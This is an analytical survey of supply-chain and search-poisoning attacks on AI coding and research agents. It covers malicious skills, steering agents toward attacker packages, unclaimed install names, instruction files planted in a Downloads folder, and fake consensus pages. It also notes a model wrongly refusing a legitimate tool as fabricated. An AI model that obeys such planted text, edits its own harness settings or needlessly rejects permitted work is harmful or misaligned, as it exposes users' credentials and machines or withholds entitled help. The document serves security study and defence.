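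Qu and colleagues conclude more broadly from this case that short malicious passages escape notice because they contain fewer suspicious words. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the skills that ran averaged 1,850 bytes and the refused ones averaged 2,214. The medians were much closer, at 1,886 and 1,964 bytes, so a few very long skills probably account for most of the difference in averages. The pip script may have succeeded, regardless of its length, because developers do change pip's settings.

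The researchers also tried static analysis, which inspects a skill's files without running them. It flagged 90.7% of the skills. Only 2.5%, or about 27 skills, got past both the static analysis and the models' own refusals. That is a good result against a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker could run the same scanner before publishing and upload only the skills it doesn't flag. Since a model wrote most of the skills, producing more takes little effort. The harness makers confirmed four of the security issues that the researchers reported and released fixes for two.

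Static analysis works best when there is code to inspect, but *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026) describes a malicious skill that contains none. The paper presents the same data theft in three forms: source code, text that spells out the malicious commands, and a plain-language description of a routine reporting procedure. In the third form, the skill describes sending the data as part of the job, so the agent writes the code to send it. To detect this, a scanner would have to judge whether the procedure makes sense for that kind of skill, because the skill contains no known malicious code to match.

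### Skills that change which packages an agent chooses

A skill can also influence only the agent's choice of packages, without changing the agent's code. Liu and colleagues call this dependency steering. The attacker registers a package, alters a useful skill so that agents prefer the package, and shares the skill. A user who later asks for ordinary code gets a program that depends on the attacker's package.

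The paper's measure of success, the targeted hallucination rate, is the estimated probability that the attacker's package appears among an answer's dependencies, averaged over a set of ordinary programming requests. Imports, install commands and entries in dependency files all count. If an agent answered 100 requests ten times each and 300 of the 1,000 answers used the package, the rate would be 30%.

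An attacker could write in the skill that the agent should prefer the package. According to Liu and colleagues, this often works moderately well, but a reviewer can spot a recommendation that has little to do with the skill's purpose. They therefore built a search program that rewrites a passage of the skill, tries it and scores the result. The score rises if the agent uses the package, if the passage resembles a normal company policy and if it reads naturally. An optional rule gives the lowest score to any passage that contains the package's name in plain text, so that searching the skill for the name finds nothing.

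Liu and colleagues report high attack success rates that carried over to other models and kinds of task. They also found that skill scanners and language models used as auditors had difficulty detecting the altered skills. The models they attacked included Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, open models from 2024 and early 2025 that are much weaker than those in the main coding agents of 2026. The experiments stopped once the package appeared in the answer, so they did not measure how often an agent would have installed it.

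The term "hallucination" is slightly misleading here, because the attacker can register the package before anyone uses the skill, and the package then passes an existence check.

*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper involving three of the same researchers, describes a neutral prompting attack. The skill mentions no package and gives no dangerous instruction. It only encourages the model to be imaginative and thorough. A model that tries to cover every possibility considers less familiar packages, and more of the names it writes do not exist. Instead of choosing a package in advance, the attacker registers the nonexistent names that come up most often.

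Adding a sentence of such encouragement to a skill had little effect. The researchers instead had a model rewrite a Python skill from SkillsMP over 50 rounds, keeping the versions that produced the most invented names in each round. They used 5% of the prompts for this search and tested the result on the other 95%, so the skill could not succeed just by fitting the test prompts.

On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of answers with at least one invented package rose from 3.53% with the original skill to 57.76% with the altered one. For packages that had recently become popular, it rose from 4.54% to 78.99%. But on the 14-billion-parameter version, the share for recent Stack Overflow questions rose only from 14.77% to 15.32%.

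The altered skills sometimes contained odd or pushy wording that a scanner or careful reader might notice, so the researchers made a second version that kept each skill's normal purpose and tone. This version roughly doubled the share of affected answers on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to between 8% and 17% depending on the questions.

The paper's figures for install commands need careful reading. It defines both measures as shares of all answers, so the share with an invented name in an install command cannot exceed the share with an invented name anywhere. But in one test of the model Gemma 3, the figures are 66.49% for install commands and 11.26% overall. The install figures probably count only answers that contained an install command.

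Hsu and colleagues then ran the skills in three harnesses and counted how often the agent tried to install an invented package. With the original skill, it did so in 1% to 3% of cases. With the strongest version, the rate rose to 91% in Claude Code, 82% in OpenHands and 60% in OpenCode. With the less conspicuous version, it rose to between 28% and 43%.

The figure for Claude Code probably describes Anthropic's harness running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that was particularly easy to influence, rather than Claude. The paper states that its experiments used Qwen unless it names another model, and it names none for this test. An attempted installation also fails unless the attacker has registered that exact name.

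According to Hsu and colleagues, the attack evaded static scanners, language models that reviewed the skill, and agents that tested it. The text is hard to fault because legitimate skills also commonly advise agents to be thorough. To detect the attack, a reviewer would probably have to run an agent with and without the skill and compare the packages it requests. That takes far more work than reading a file, and a store with hundreds of thousands of skills could hardly do it for every update.

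### Malicious skills in circulation

Researchers wrote the skills used in these experiments. The largest source of evidence about skills published by other people is a survey by the security vendor Ox Security. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills.

Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or a poisoned tool description, and 16% ran code during installation or import. Among the suspicious skills, 26% contained prompt injection or a poisoned tool description, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and none ran code during installation or import. A scanner that looks only for install-time code would therefore miss all of the suspicious skills.

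The skill percentages, like those for servers, appear to be shares of flagged components, not of everything Ox examined. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of flagged skills, so readers cannot work out how likely a randomly chosen skill is to be malicious. An instruction to send data out is not always an attack, since a skill for posting messages or uploading reports must contain one. Ox sells security products and has an interest in showing that older tools miss this kind of threat. Its finding that attacks in skills use text more than install scripts is still plausible, because a skill is mostly text.

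The survey also suggests limits to comparing each new version of a component with the last. Ox reports that 82% of the servers were malicious in the first version it saw, so there was no clean version to compare against. It also reports that 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where users cannot inspect the code and may not notice when it changes.

### Install commands for names that nobody owns

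Documentation can lead an agent to an attacker even if its author was honest and nobody has altered it. A company may write an install command before publishing the package, then publish it under another name. It may misspell the package name, or delete an old package but leave up the page that mentions it. A setup command may also use a web address whose domain the company has let expire. In each case the name is available, and whoever registers it controls what the command installs.

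Such mistakes are probably more likely to survive in an llms.txt file than in a README. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* notes that people rarely open the file in a browser. Its owner may therefore forget to update it and hear no complaints when a command fails.

In August 2026, researchers at a company that Tom's Hardware identifies as Pandex published a search for these names across 6,214 active domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. According to a press account quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), 120 of the 8,265 files pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain. Each of the 120 was on a different site, so about 2% of the sites had such a file.

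Reports differ on the other figures. Tom's Hardware gives 8,565 files and 237 references. Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), a Russian report that follows Ars Technica, gives 8,265 files and 227 instructions. The paired figures differ by one digit each, so one report may contain copying errors. Both totals include abandoned web domains as well as install commands for missing packages, and some of the references that Tom's Hardware counts were to packages that had moved or whose details were out of date.

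The researchers registered a few of the unclaimed names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run. According to Tom's Hardware, the first contact came after four minutes. According to the other accounts, a contact came from a Fortune 500 company's network within an hour. A few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups.

The packages also reported which programs had started the installation, so agents can be distinguished from people and scanners among these contacts. This was not possible with the download counts for `huggingface-cli` and `react-codeshift`. The programs included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. The published accounts do not include the number of contacts that came from agents. It is also unclear from the record of programs where an agent read the name, which may also have appeared in the company's ordinary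 documentation.

In a separate, more direct test, the researchers asked agents to build a small Node.js project with a vendor's software, using all of the vendor's documentation. The request did not mention llms.txt or contain a link. Tom's Hardware reports that two GPT-5 models, Luna and Sol, ran the researchers' package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort about 30% of the time. It concludes that the most advanced models were the most vulnerable, but Opus 4.8 was also an advanced model, so the difference may come from how each company trains its models or from the harness.

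At least one attacker had the same idea first. Clerk, which provides login systems for websites, had an llms.txt file with an npx command for one of its tools. Хакер reports that the package named in the command did not exist on npm until an unknown person registered the name and uploaded malware.

Clerk explained that the command was meant to run a program of that name in its genuine npm package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`. If a developer has followed the steps in order and already installed the plugin, npx runs the program from the developer's machine. Otherwise, npx searches the registry for a *package* with the program's name and downloads the malware. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the malware reached anyone.

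The `huggingface-cli` case involved the same confusion between a program and its package, but an agent reading Clerk's file could have made the mistake just by following the official documentation. As with `react-codeshift`, using a model that invents fewer names would not reduce the risk. Security software on the machine may not react, since a trusted agent is using npm to download a package from the usual registry.

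It is unclear how many agents read llms.txt files. Common Crawl, which archives the web, summarizes several attempts to measure this. The largest, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, covered 137,210 domains. It found that 28% published the file and that 97% of those files had never received a request. Semrush watched one site for two months and saw no visits from the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity or Google.

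These results suggest that most llms.txt files currently pose little danger, but they do not contradict the Pandex experiment. Crawlers collect pages in bulk for training or search, while a coding agent fetches documentation when a user asks it to work with a particular product. As webhosting.today (2026) argues, an attack needs only one agent that reads the file on demand. The average site in the Ahrefs study also probably gets far fewer visits from such agents than the site of a company that sells developer tools.

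Some owners of llms.txt files are dishonest. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* examined several hundred thousand of these files. It classified 2.54% as parked domains, whose owners advertised them to agents, and found words typical of spam in 1.20%. A small share contained instructions to the model reading the file, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. An agent has more reason to resist such instructions than a plausible install command from a vendor whose software the user has chosen.

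### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

An instruction file can reach an agent just by being in the folder where the agent starts, whereas skills and vendor documentation reach it because somebody chose the skill or product. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes an AGENTS.md file that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file was aimed at Codex and looked like normal engineering guidelines, but it contained an instruction to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package. The campaign behind the package had gone unnoticed for about two years, and npm has since removed the package.

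Nobody knows how the file got onto the computer. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, suggest that a website could have put it there, since a browser may save a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user. Operating systems warn users before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. A browsing agent could also visit the malicious page itself and download the file, and an agent in a later session could then follow its instructions.

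The attack then works only if the user starts Codex in the Downloads folder, for any task, and the folder is marked as trusted. This happens once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so Codex would run the attacker's command again in later sessions, in any project.

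The file was 13 kilobytes long, and Weizman and Samet think its length and dull tone helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. This may still be compatible with the finding by Qu and colleagues that shorter malicious skills succeed more often. A long file of ordinary guidelines can contain only a few malicious lines, and in both cases those lines look like routine work.

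The same attack did not work on Claude Code, so the researchers wrote a different one. In a CLAUDE.md file, they asked Claude to save a small change to its settings, describing the new value as the address of the company's internal gateway. The change sends Claude Code's requests to the attacker's server instead of Anthropic's. Each request includes the token that keeps the user logged in, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account.

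Claude made the change in about half of the tests. The next time Claude Code started in the folder, the attacker's server could then pose as the model and send the harness commands to run outside its sandbox. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers ran code in the first session by having Claude Code start a second agent that immediately connected through their server.

The 50% for Claude Code and the 90% for Codex are not comparable, because the files, methods and damage all differed. Help Net Security also notes that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change. The attack's success rate against real users would depend on whether they approve it.

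Forever's own data suggest that the conditions are not rare. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. But a customer is presumably a company, which would count if even one employee did this, so the share of sessions that start in Downloads could be very small. Forever sells software that monitors agents, and it has described only one planted file outside its own tests.

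Weizman and Samet say OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended, just like a browser that displays a phishing page. They advise users not to start agents in the Downloads folder, to read any instruction file they did not write, and to leave approval requests and sandboxes switched on. They also advise anyone who finds a planted file to assume their login token has leaked and replace it.

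They are right that the model alone cannot tell that the file is malicious, because it looks like thousands of legitimate ones. But the harness controls which folders are trusted, and it could refuse to treat Downloads as a project, or ask before loading an instruction file that came from the web. It could also prevent the agent from editing the harness's own settings, which was the first step of both attacks. The comparison with browsers supports this view better than theirs, because browser makers built in warnings about known phishing pages instead of leaving the problem to users.

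## Manipulated search results (2024–2026)

When a user asks an agent to recommend a product, such as a password manager, the agent searches the web. An attacker can try to exploit this through search poisoning, which means publishing pages designed to rank in search results and mislead whoever relies on them.

Manipulation of search results is older than language models. Search engine optimization (SEO) means making a page rank higher, and much of it is legitimate. Search engines prohibit some methods, such as filling a page with keywords or building networks of sites that link to each other. Some attackers also used cloaking, in which a website detects a search engine's crawler and shows it a different page from the one people see. These methods could only get a person to click on a result, and that person could still look at the page's address and design before trusting it.

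A search agent reads web pages and gives the user a single answer, so the user may never see the pages. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing pages so that these answers mention or recommend the pages' subject. Like search engine optimization (SEO), it ranges from ordinary marketing to fraud.

### The first experiments on models as readers

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity, which answered questions from search results. They published 50 pages about invented products on a website they controlled and hid instructions to the model in some of the pages. Bing Copilot then recommended a camera with a manipulated page 2.5 times as often as a comparable camera.

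Without the attack, Bing always recommended both cameras, so the attacker gained by getting the rival camera dropped from the recommendations. In a separate test against cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, hidden instructions raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

Nestaas and colleagues also let several of four competing sellers attack at once. Each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but as more of them attacked, they all got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. The researchers call this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, which they tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

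In most tests, the researchers told the service to search their own website, because their pages would not have ranked in a normal search. The rates therefore apply only to pages that are already among the results.

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended testing from hidden instructions to many kinds of unreliable pages, including advertising and misinformation. Each of their 300 test cases paired a harmless question with a misleading page, which they inserted into the genuine results of the agent's first search. They tested 17 models in three harnesses. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest harness, which ran one search with the user's exact words and passed the results to the model. Models that reasoned before answering generally resisted better, and false claims that were hard to verify were the most effective.

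The researchers kept a test case only if a baseline agent had fallen for its misleading page and had answered safely without it. This selection makes the test good at comparing models, but it raises all the rates, so the 90.5% does not estimate how often a typical misleading page succeeds.

They also found that, even without an attack, 380 of 8,933 highly ranked results for ordinary questions (4.3%) came from content farms, which mass-produce shallow pages, or from similarly unreliable sites.

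### Being ranked, being read and being believed

An attack through search succeeds only if the search engine ranks the attacker's page among the results, the agent reads the page, and the model then repeats its claims or acts on them. Most experiments begin after the ranking step, because publishing misleading pages on the real web could harm people who find them.

Agents make the ranking step harder in one respect, because they write their own search queries and change them as they learn more, so the attacker can guess the topic but not the exact words. But an agent may search dozens of times for one report, which gives the attacker's page more chances to appear.

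An attacker can also edit a page that already ranks in search results. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called WARP, in which researchers changed about 13 words on a single page of user-written content, such as a forum thread, that research agents often retrieved. Three open-source agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. The researchers simulated the search results and did not attack commercial products. But anyone with a forum account can make such an edit, and a filter for new websites would not catch it.

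Whether the agent reads a page depends partly on the harness. Some harnesses return the full text of each search result, so the agent reads any page that ranks high enough to be returned. In others, the model must first pick the page from a list of results.

Attackers could also use cloaking at this step. Requests from an agent's page fetcher have recognizable features, so a website could show the false page only to agents. A person who later checked the agent's citation would see a harmless page. Luo and colleagues found no study of this among the 34 they reviewed.

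### Thirteen models and five kinds of manipulation

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of belief in manipulated search results. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question asks for a recommendation, which gives the attacker an obvious place to insert an invented product or service. The technology questions cover installable software such as VPNs, password managers and antivirus programs.

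Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean search results and six times with manipulated ones. That makes 308 cases per model, 264 of them with an attack. The agent's first search always returned saved Google results, and in the attacks the attacker's pages replaced the top result or the top three. Later searches on other topics went to the live web and returned clean results. An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended the attacker's product, even if it also advised consulting a professional, and no answer recommended the product when the results were clean.

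The researchers tested five kinds of manipulation, one of them in two versions.

| What the attacker fakes | Average success, 13 models | Highest success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text: instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% (Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash) |
| Hidden text: false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Snippet: a claim that the page itself does not contain | 1.2% | 4.5% (MiniMax M2.7) |
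| Authority: one page that looks like a study or expert article | 14.2% | 27.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Consensus: three different kinds of page that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Citation chain: a study, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

Across all attacks, the success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the 264 attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded (0.8%). Larger models were not always safer, since the rate was 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 6.4% for the small GPT-5.4-nano. The citation chain succeeded in 65.7% of cases on the technology questions across all models.

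Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures in 264 tests, but in eight cases its answer moved noticeably toward the attacker's claim without recommending the product. A model with a true failure rate of about 1% could also pass all 264 tests by luck.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attack pages and judged the answers, although it was also one of the models tested. To check for bias, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 also judge a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, and the two judges agreed on every one.

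### Why agreement works better than instructions

An attacker may succeed more often by hiding false evidence in a web page than by hiding instructions. Both versions of the hidden text used the same parts of the page, which a browser does not display but a program may extract. On Gemini 3 Flash, instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases and false evidence in 18.2%. Chen and colleagues explain that safety training teaches models to recognize and refuse commands in web content. False evidence contains no command to refuse, and the user has asked the agent to weigh evidence.

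The other twelve models also rarely accepted hidden evidence, at rates of 4.5% or less. A claim on one page, without an impressive source or other pages that agree, seems to have little effect on most models.

To find out what gives a claim more weight, the researchers varied the number of fake sources in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. In the consensus attack, success rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same authoritative source two or three times made almost no difference. Every added page, including the copies, replaced a genuine result, which suggests that the loss of genuine results does not explain the rise.

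The position of the fake pages in the list mattered less than expected. Three fake pages that agreed with each other succeeded in 77.3% of cases at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. Because the test used so few questions, the dip in the middle could be chance, but the test could also have missed a moderate effect. If position doesn't matter, an attacker only needs to get the pages into the first ten results, which is easier than reaching the top.

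The most resistant models avoided manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged some results as apparently coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per case on average, which suggests that it relied more on its training data. This protects users who ask about antivirus software, which that data covered often, but might not help with a product released last month.

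Asking a model to review its own answer may not help much. In the technology cases where the attack succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.609 out of 1 on average, while a separate model rated the same answers at 0.297.

### Multiplying by the chance of ranking

All these rates assume that the attacker's pages already appear in the search results. Estimating the risk from a real attack requires multiplying the rates by the chance that the pages appear there, which SearchGEO did not measure.

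Suppose an attacker publishes three pages that agree with each other, and each has a 30% chance of appearing when an agent running Gemini 3 Flash searches. If the chances are independent, exactly one page appears in 44.1% of searches, two in 18.9% and all three in 2.7%. With success rates of 39% for one page, 55% for two and 77% for three, the attack succeeds in about 30% of all searches. If each page has only a 1% chance of appearing, it succeeds in about 1.2%.

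Both probabilities are invented for the example. In practice, one attacker's pages would probably all rank or all fail to rank, because the attacker would promote them in the same way. If all three appeared in 1% of searches and none in the rest, the attack would succeed in about 0.8% of searches. Either way, the result depends far more on the chance of ranking, which is unknown, than on the number of sources.

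The chance is probably highest for subjects that few people have written about, such as new software projects, because the attacker's pages have less competition.

### When the recommendation is an install command

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test in which relying on the search results would lead to an installation. They asked the models about skills for OpenClaw, the personal assistant, in ten situations where a mistake could have serious consequences. In the attack condition, three fake sources recommended a skill that the researchers had made up. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it and gave the exact install command in all ten cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

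With clean search results, however, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases. In eight, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw itself, or the idea of installing a skill for it, as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. Claude's perfect score under attack is therefore weak evidence that it could tell false skills from real ones, because it rejected real ones too.

The researchers then repeated the attack with six tasks for each of three agent systems (OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills and Hermes). GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the 18 fabricated skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none. Claude's wrongful rejections seem to be specific to OpenClaw, since it made none in three clean questions about Hermes or in eight about ordinary developer tools. It also stopped rejecting the system in four lower-stakes versions of the OpenClaw questions, where the skill would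 only read information, but it still gave no useful answer in three of them.

GPT-5.4-mini was far more vulnerable in the skill cases than in the main test, where it fell for only 0.8% of the attacks. The most likely reason is that the model had enough information about established products to ignore the fake pages, but too little about skills to contradict them. Hidden instructions never worked on it in the main test, but they succeeded in all four skill cases where the researchers tried them.

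These are small samples, and the agents recommended commands but did not run them. The made-up skills also were not in any store, so a real attacker would have to publish one under the recommended name.

### A warning prompt and a different harness

The researchers tested two changes to the agent on three of the more vulnerable models. One was a prompt that told the agent to rank its sources by quality, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat all web content as possibly hostile. The other replaced the simple harness with OpenClaw's.

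| Model | Simple harness | With warning prompt | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning prompt lowered the overall rate for all three models, but Gemini 3 Flash still fell for the citation chain in 68.2% of cases, slightly more than without the prompt. An agent that looks for two or three sources before accepting a claim will find them in a citation chain.

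OpenClaw's harness made two models safer and Gemini 3 Flash less safe. Gemini did worse mainly on pages that imitated an authority, where its rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers did not identify which part of the harness was responsible. The experiments with poisoned setup instructions also showed that a harness can make one model safer and another less safe.

The figures for OpenClaw also come from an altered version. By default, OpenClaw searched in only 29% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3% with MiniMax M2.7, so the researchers told it to search every time. An unaltered OpenClaw would have encountered fewer attacks because it searched less often.

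### Ten agents and increasingly convincing fakes

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (September 2026), Bi, Wang and colleagues studied what agents did after they encountered a false claim. They added 770 poisoned pages about invented brands to a private collection of 72,039 real web pages. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading. Searches returned only titles, addresses and dates, so agents had to choose which pages to open.

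The false claim and the number of poisoned pages stayed the same across three levels, but the pages became more convincing. The simplest pages just asserted the claim, often in something like a personal post. Pages at the next level worked it into a natural-looking guide or review. The most elaborate pages supported it with ratings, certificates, reports and customer comments.

The main measure is the fooled rate, the share of runs in which the agent recommended the invented brand after seeing it in the search results. For Claude Opus 4.8, this rose from 29.7% with simple assertions to 51.6% with the most elaborate pages. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 33.3% to 46.8%. Kimi K3 showed no such rise, with rates of 37.5% and 35.9%.

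These rates are much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of zero in SearchGEO, although Claude Opus 4.8 is newer and larger. The tests differ in their questions, languages, number of false pages and freedom to search, so the two models' results are not directly comparable. Still, a perfect result in one search test does not show that the model's maker has solved the problem.

A warning prompt again helped some models more than others. At the most elaborate level, it lowered the fooled rate to 18.8% for Kimi K3 and 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, but only to 42.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting a model reason before answering lowered the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models that Bi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning.

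The researchers counted an agent as verifying the brand only if it searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not written. Agents did this in about 2% of runs without the warning prompt and 17% with it.

With the warning prompt, 23 runs first accepted the false brand and later checked it, and about 17 of them dropped it from the final answer. Bi and colleagues conclude that verification rarely leads agents to correct themselves, but these figures suggest that it usually does, and that the problem is how rarely agents verify. The numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, especially for the most convincing pages, where only three runs qualified.

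### Inventing the standard of comparison

In November, Luo and colleagues reported an attack they call agenda seeding, which changes what the agent compares without claiming that the attacker's product is the best.

The experiment used 20 product categories, such as portable power stations, each with five invented products scored on four ordinary criteria. In each category, one product was clearly the best and the attacker's product came third. A model wrote 18 honest pages for each category, or six in a version that imitated a little-discussed subject. The attacker could add three pages. The agent searched in three rounds, reading the top four results for each query, and then wrote a report naming its first choice.

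The attack works in stages:

1. One of the attacker's pages is a sensible buying guide. It agrees with the honest reviews and does not mention the attacker's product, but adds that most reviewers overlook a certain technical measure, which the attacker has made up.
2. The agent reads the guide and searches for the measure in a later round.
3. It finds the attacker's other two pages, which explain the measure and report that the attacker's product scores highest on it.
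4. The agent includes the measure in its report, and may let it decide the ranking.

The researchers compared this with ordinary promotion and with promotion plus an instruction to the agent, again using three pages. They ran 100 trials of each on three models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.

| Attack | Attacker's product chosen, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product chosen, 6 honest pages |
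|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% |
| Invented measure | 16% | 28% |

The agent searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs with many honest pages and 88% of runs with few, and almost every report mentioned it. The models gave it different weights. With few honest pages, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose it in 7.5%.

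The attack depended less on the follow-up search than the description suggests, because when there were few honest pages, the agent usually found the pages about the measure in its first round. Without the buying guide, the attack succeeded less often but still worked in 10% to 19% of runs on two of the models.

Promotion failed almost completely here, even though three pages of different kinds all praised the same product. In SearchGEO, a similar consensus fooled Gemini 3 Flash in most cases. The two studies differed in the models tested and in the honest evidence available. Here, the honest evidence covered the attacker's product and showed that another was better. In SearchGEO, the researchers had just made up the product, so the genuine results could not mention it and nothing contradicted the fake pages. A newly uploaded malicious package would be in the same position, because no honest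 reviewer would have written about it yet.

The test used only a basic search engine and a few hundred pages written by a model. Luo and colleagues present it as proof that the attack is possible, not as an estimate of how well it would work against commercial products. Nobody has tested the attack on an agent choosing between software packages.

### Cases outside the laboratory

In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report tested the whole sequence on the live web. According to Bi and colleagues, they invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published false expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. The false pages had therefore passed the ranking step as well, though no other pages were competing for the invented name. The account does not include how many pages the investigators needed or how often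 each chatbot recommended the tracker.

Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after he used a program that ChatGPT had written with material from a scam GitHub page found in a search. The program exposed his private key. The source for this is a thread on social media, so the details depend on a single account of what happened. He ran the code himself, but a coding agent could have found the page, copied the code and run it without him.

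Attackers can also use search to send an agent to a harmful site. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which forum posts led commercial agents to malicious websites. In the tests of invented skill names, when OpenClaw installed the top result from a skill store, no person read the result or the skill first.

### Checking whether sources are independent

The consensus and citation-chain attacks work only if the agent mistakes one attacker for several sources. An obvious defense is to check whether the sources are independent before counting them.

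Luo and colleagues tested a version of this called provenance tagging. The harness records which websites have mentioned each named concept. If the agent searches for a concept that only one website has mentioned so far, the harness marks the results as single-source. The agent may still read those pages, but its conclusion must not depend on a criterion that only they support. The reasoning is that a search for a term will return pages that use it, so their agreement does not confirm that the term matters.

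The check added about 1% to the text the models processed, and in every run without an attack the agent still chose the best product. It reduced the success rate of the attack with the invented measure only from 20.0% to 15.0%. In most attacked runs, the pages about the measure came up in an ordinary search, so the harness did not mark them. An attacker who knows about the check can also mention the measure on a second website. With that change, the attack succeeded in 18.8% of runs without the check and 17.5% with it.

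Telling the agent to cross-check everything was more effective, lowering the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 8.8%. But when there was no attack, it reduced the share of runs in which the agent chose the best product from 100% to 86.2%, mostly because the agent declined to choose at all. A detector for hidden instructions made no difference because the pages contained none, and it increased the amount of text processed by 69%.

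Bi and colleagues also found that their warning prompt added an average of 1.8 searches or page visits per question and about 25% more text to process (52% for Claude Opus 4.8). Under attack, all ten agents gave slightly less useful answers with the prompt than without it.

Better evidence of independence would include who owns each website, when each page first appeared and how it has changed since. Luo et al. and Chen et al. both recommend such checks, but neither group has tested them. Ownership is often hidden, and an attacker can buy an old website or edit an old forum thread. Scoring sources by reputation has the same weakness, because WARP succeeded by changing a page that agents already used.

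To find an install command, an agent could ignore popularity and look for the project's own website or repository, or a harness could restrict the agent to an allowlist of domains. Requiring several independent sources would also reject many legitimate packages, because a library released last week may be described only on its author's page.

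## Asking a person to confirm

Requiring several independent sources would reject a genuine library that only its author has written about. The developer who asked for that library may recognise it, so the harness could instead show them the install command and wait for an answer. Coding agents used to do this before almost every command. By late 2026, Claude Code and Cursor had replaced most of these prompts with a sandbox or a second model by default, and Codex and Copilot offered something similar as an option.

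### From constant prompts to automated approvers

*Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (Ramel, March 2026) reports that Copilot stopped to ask for permission nine times in one test and 13 times in another. Some of the requests were to fetch data from GitHub and to repeat a word count.

A sandbox can reduce these interruptions by restricting the files and network addresses that a command can reach. The harness can then run many commands without asking, because the operating system limits the harm they can do. According to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026), earlier versions of Codex had a single setting with three levels of freedom, called suggest, auto-edit and full-auto. Codex now has one setting for when the agent must ask and another for what the sandbox lets its commands do.

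Developers also let agents approve their own actions. GitHub (2026) added a choice of permission levels to Copilot in the code editor VS Code that spring, including Autopilot, in which the agent works until the task is finished. According to its *Run Modes*, Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users on 22 May 2026. A week later it released a new recommended default, Auto-review, in which a model judges the riskier actions. Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, became the default on most individual and team plans in August.

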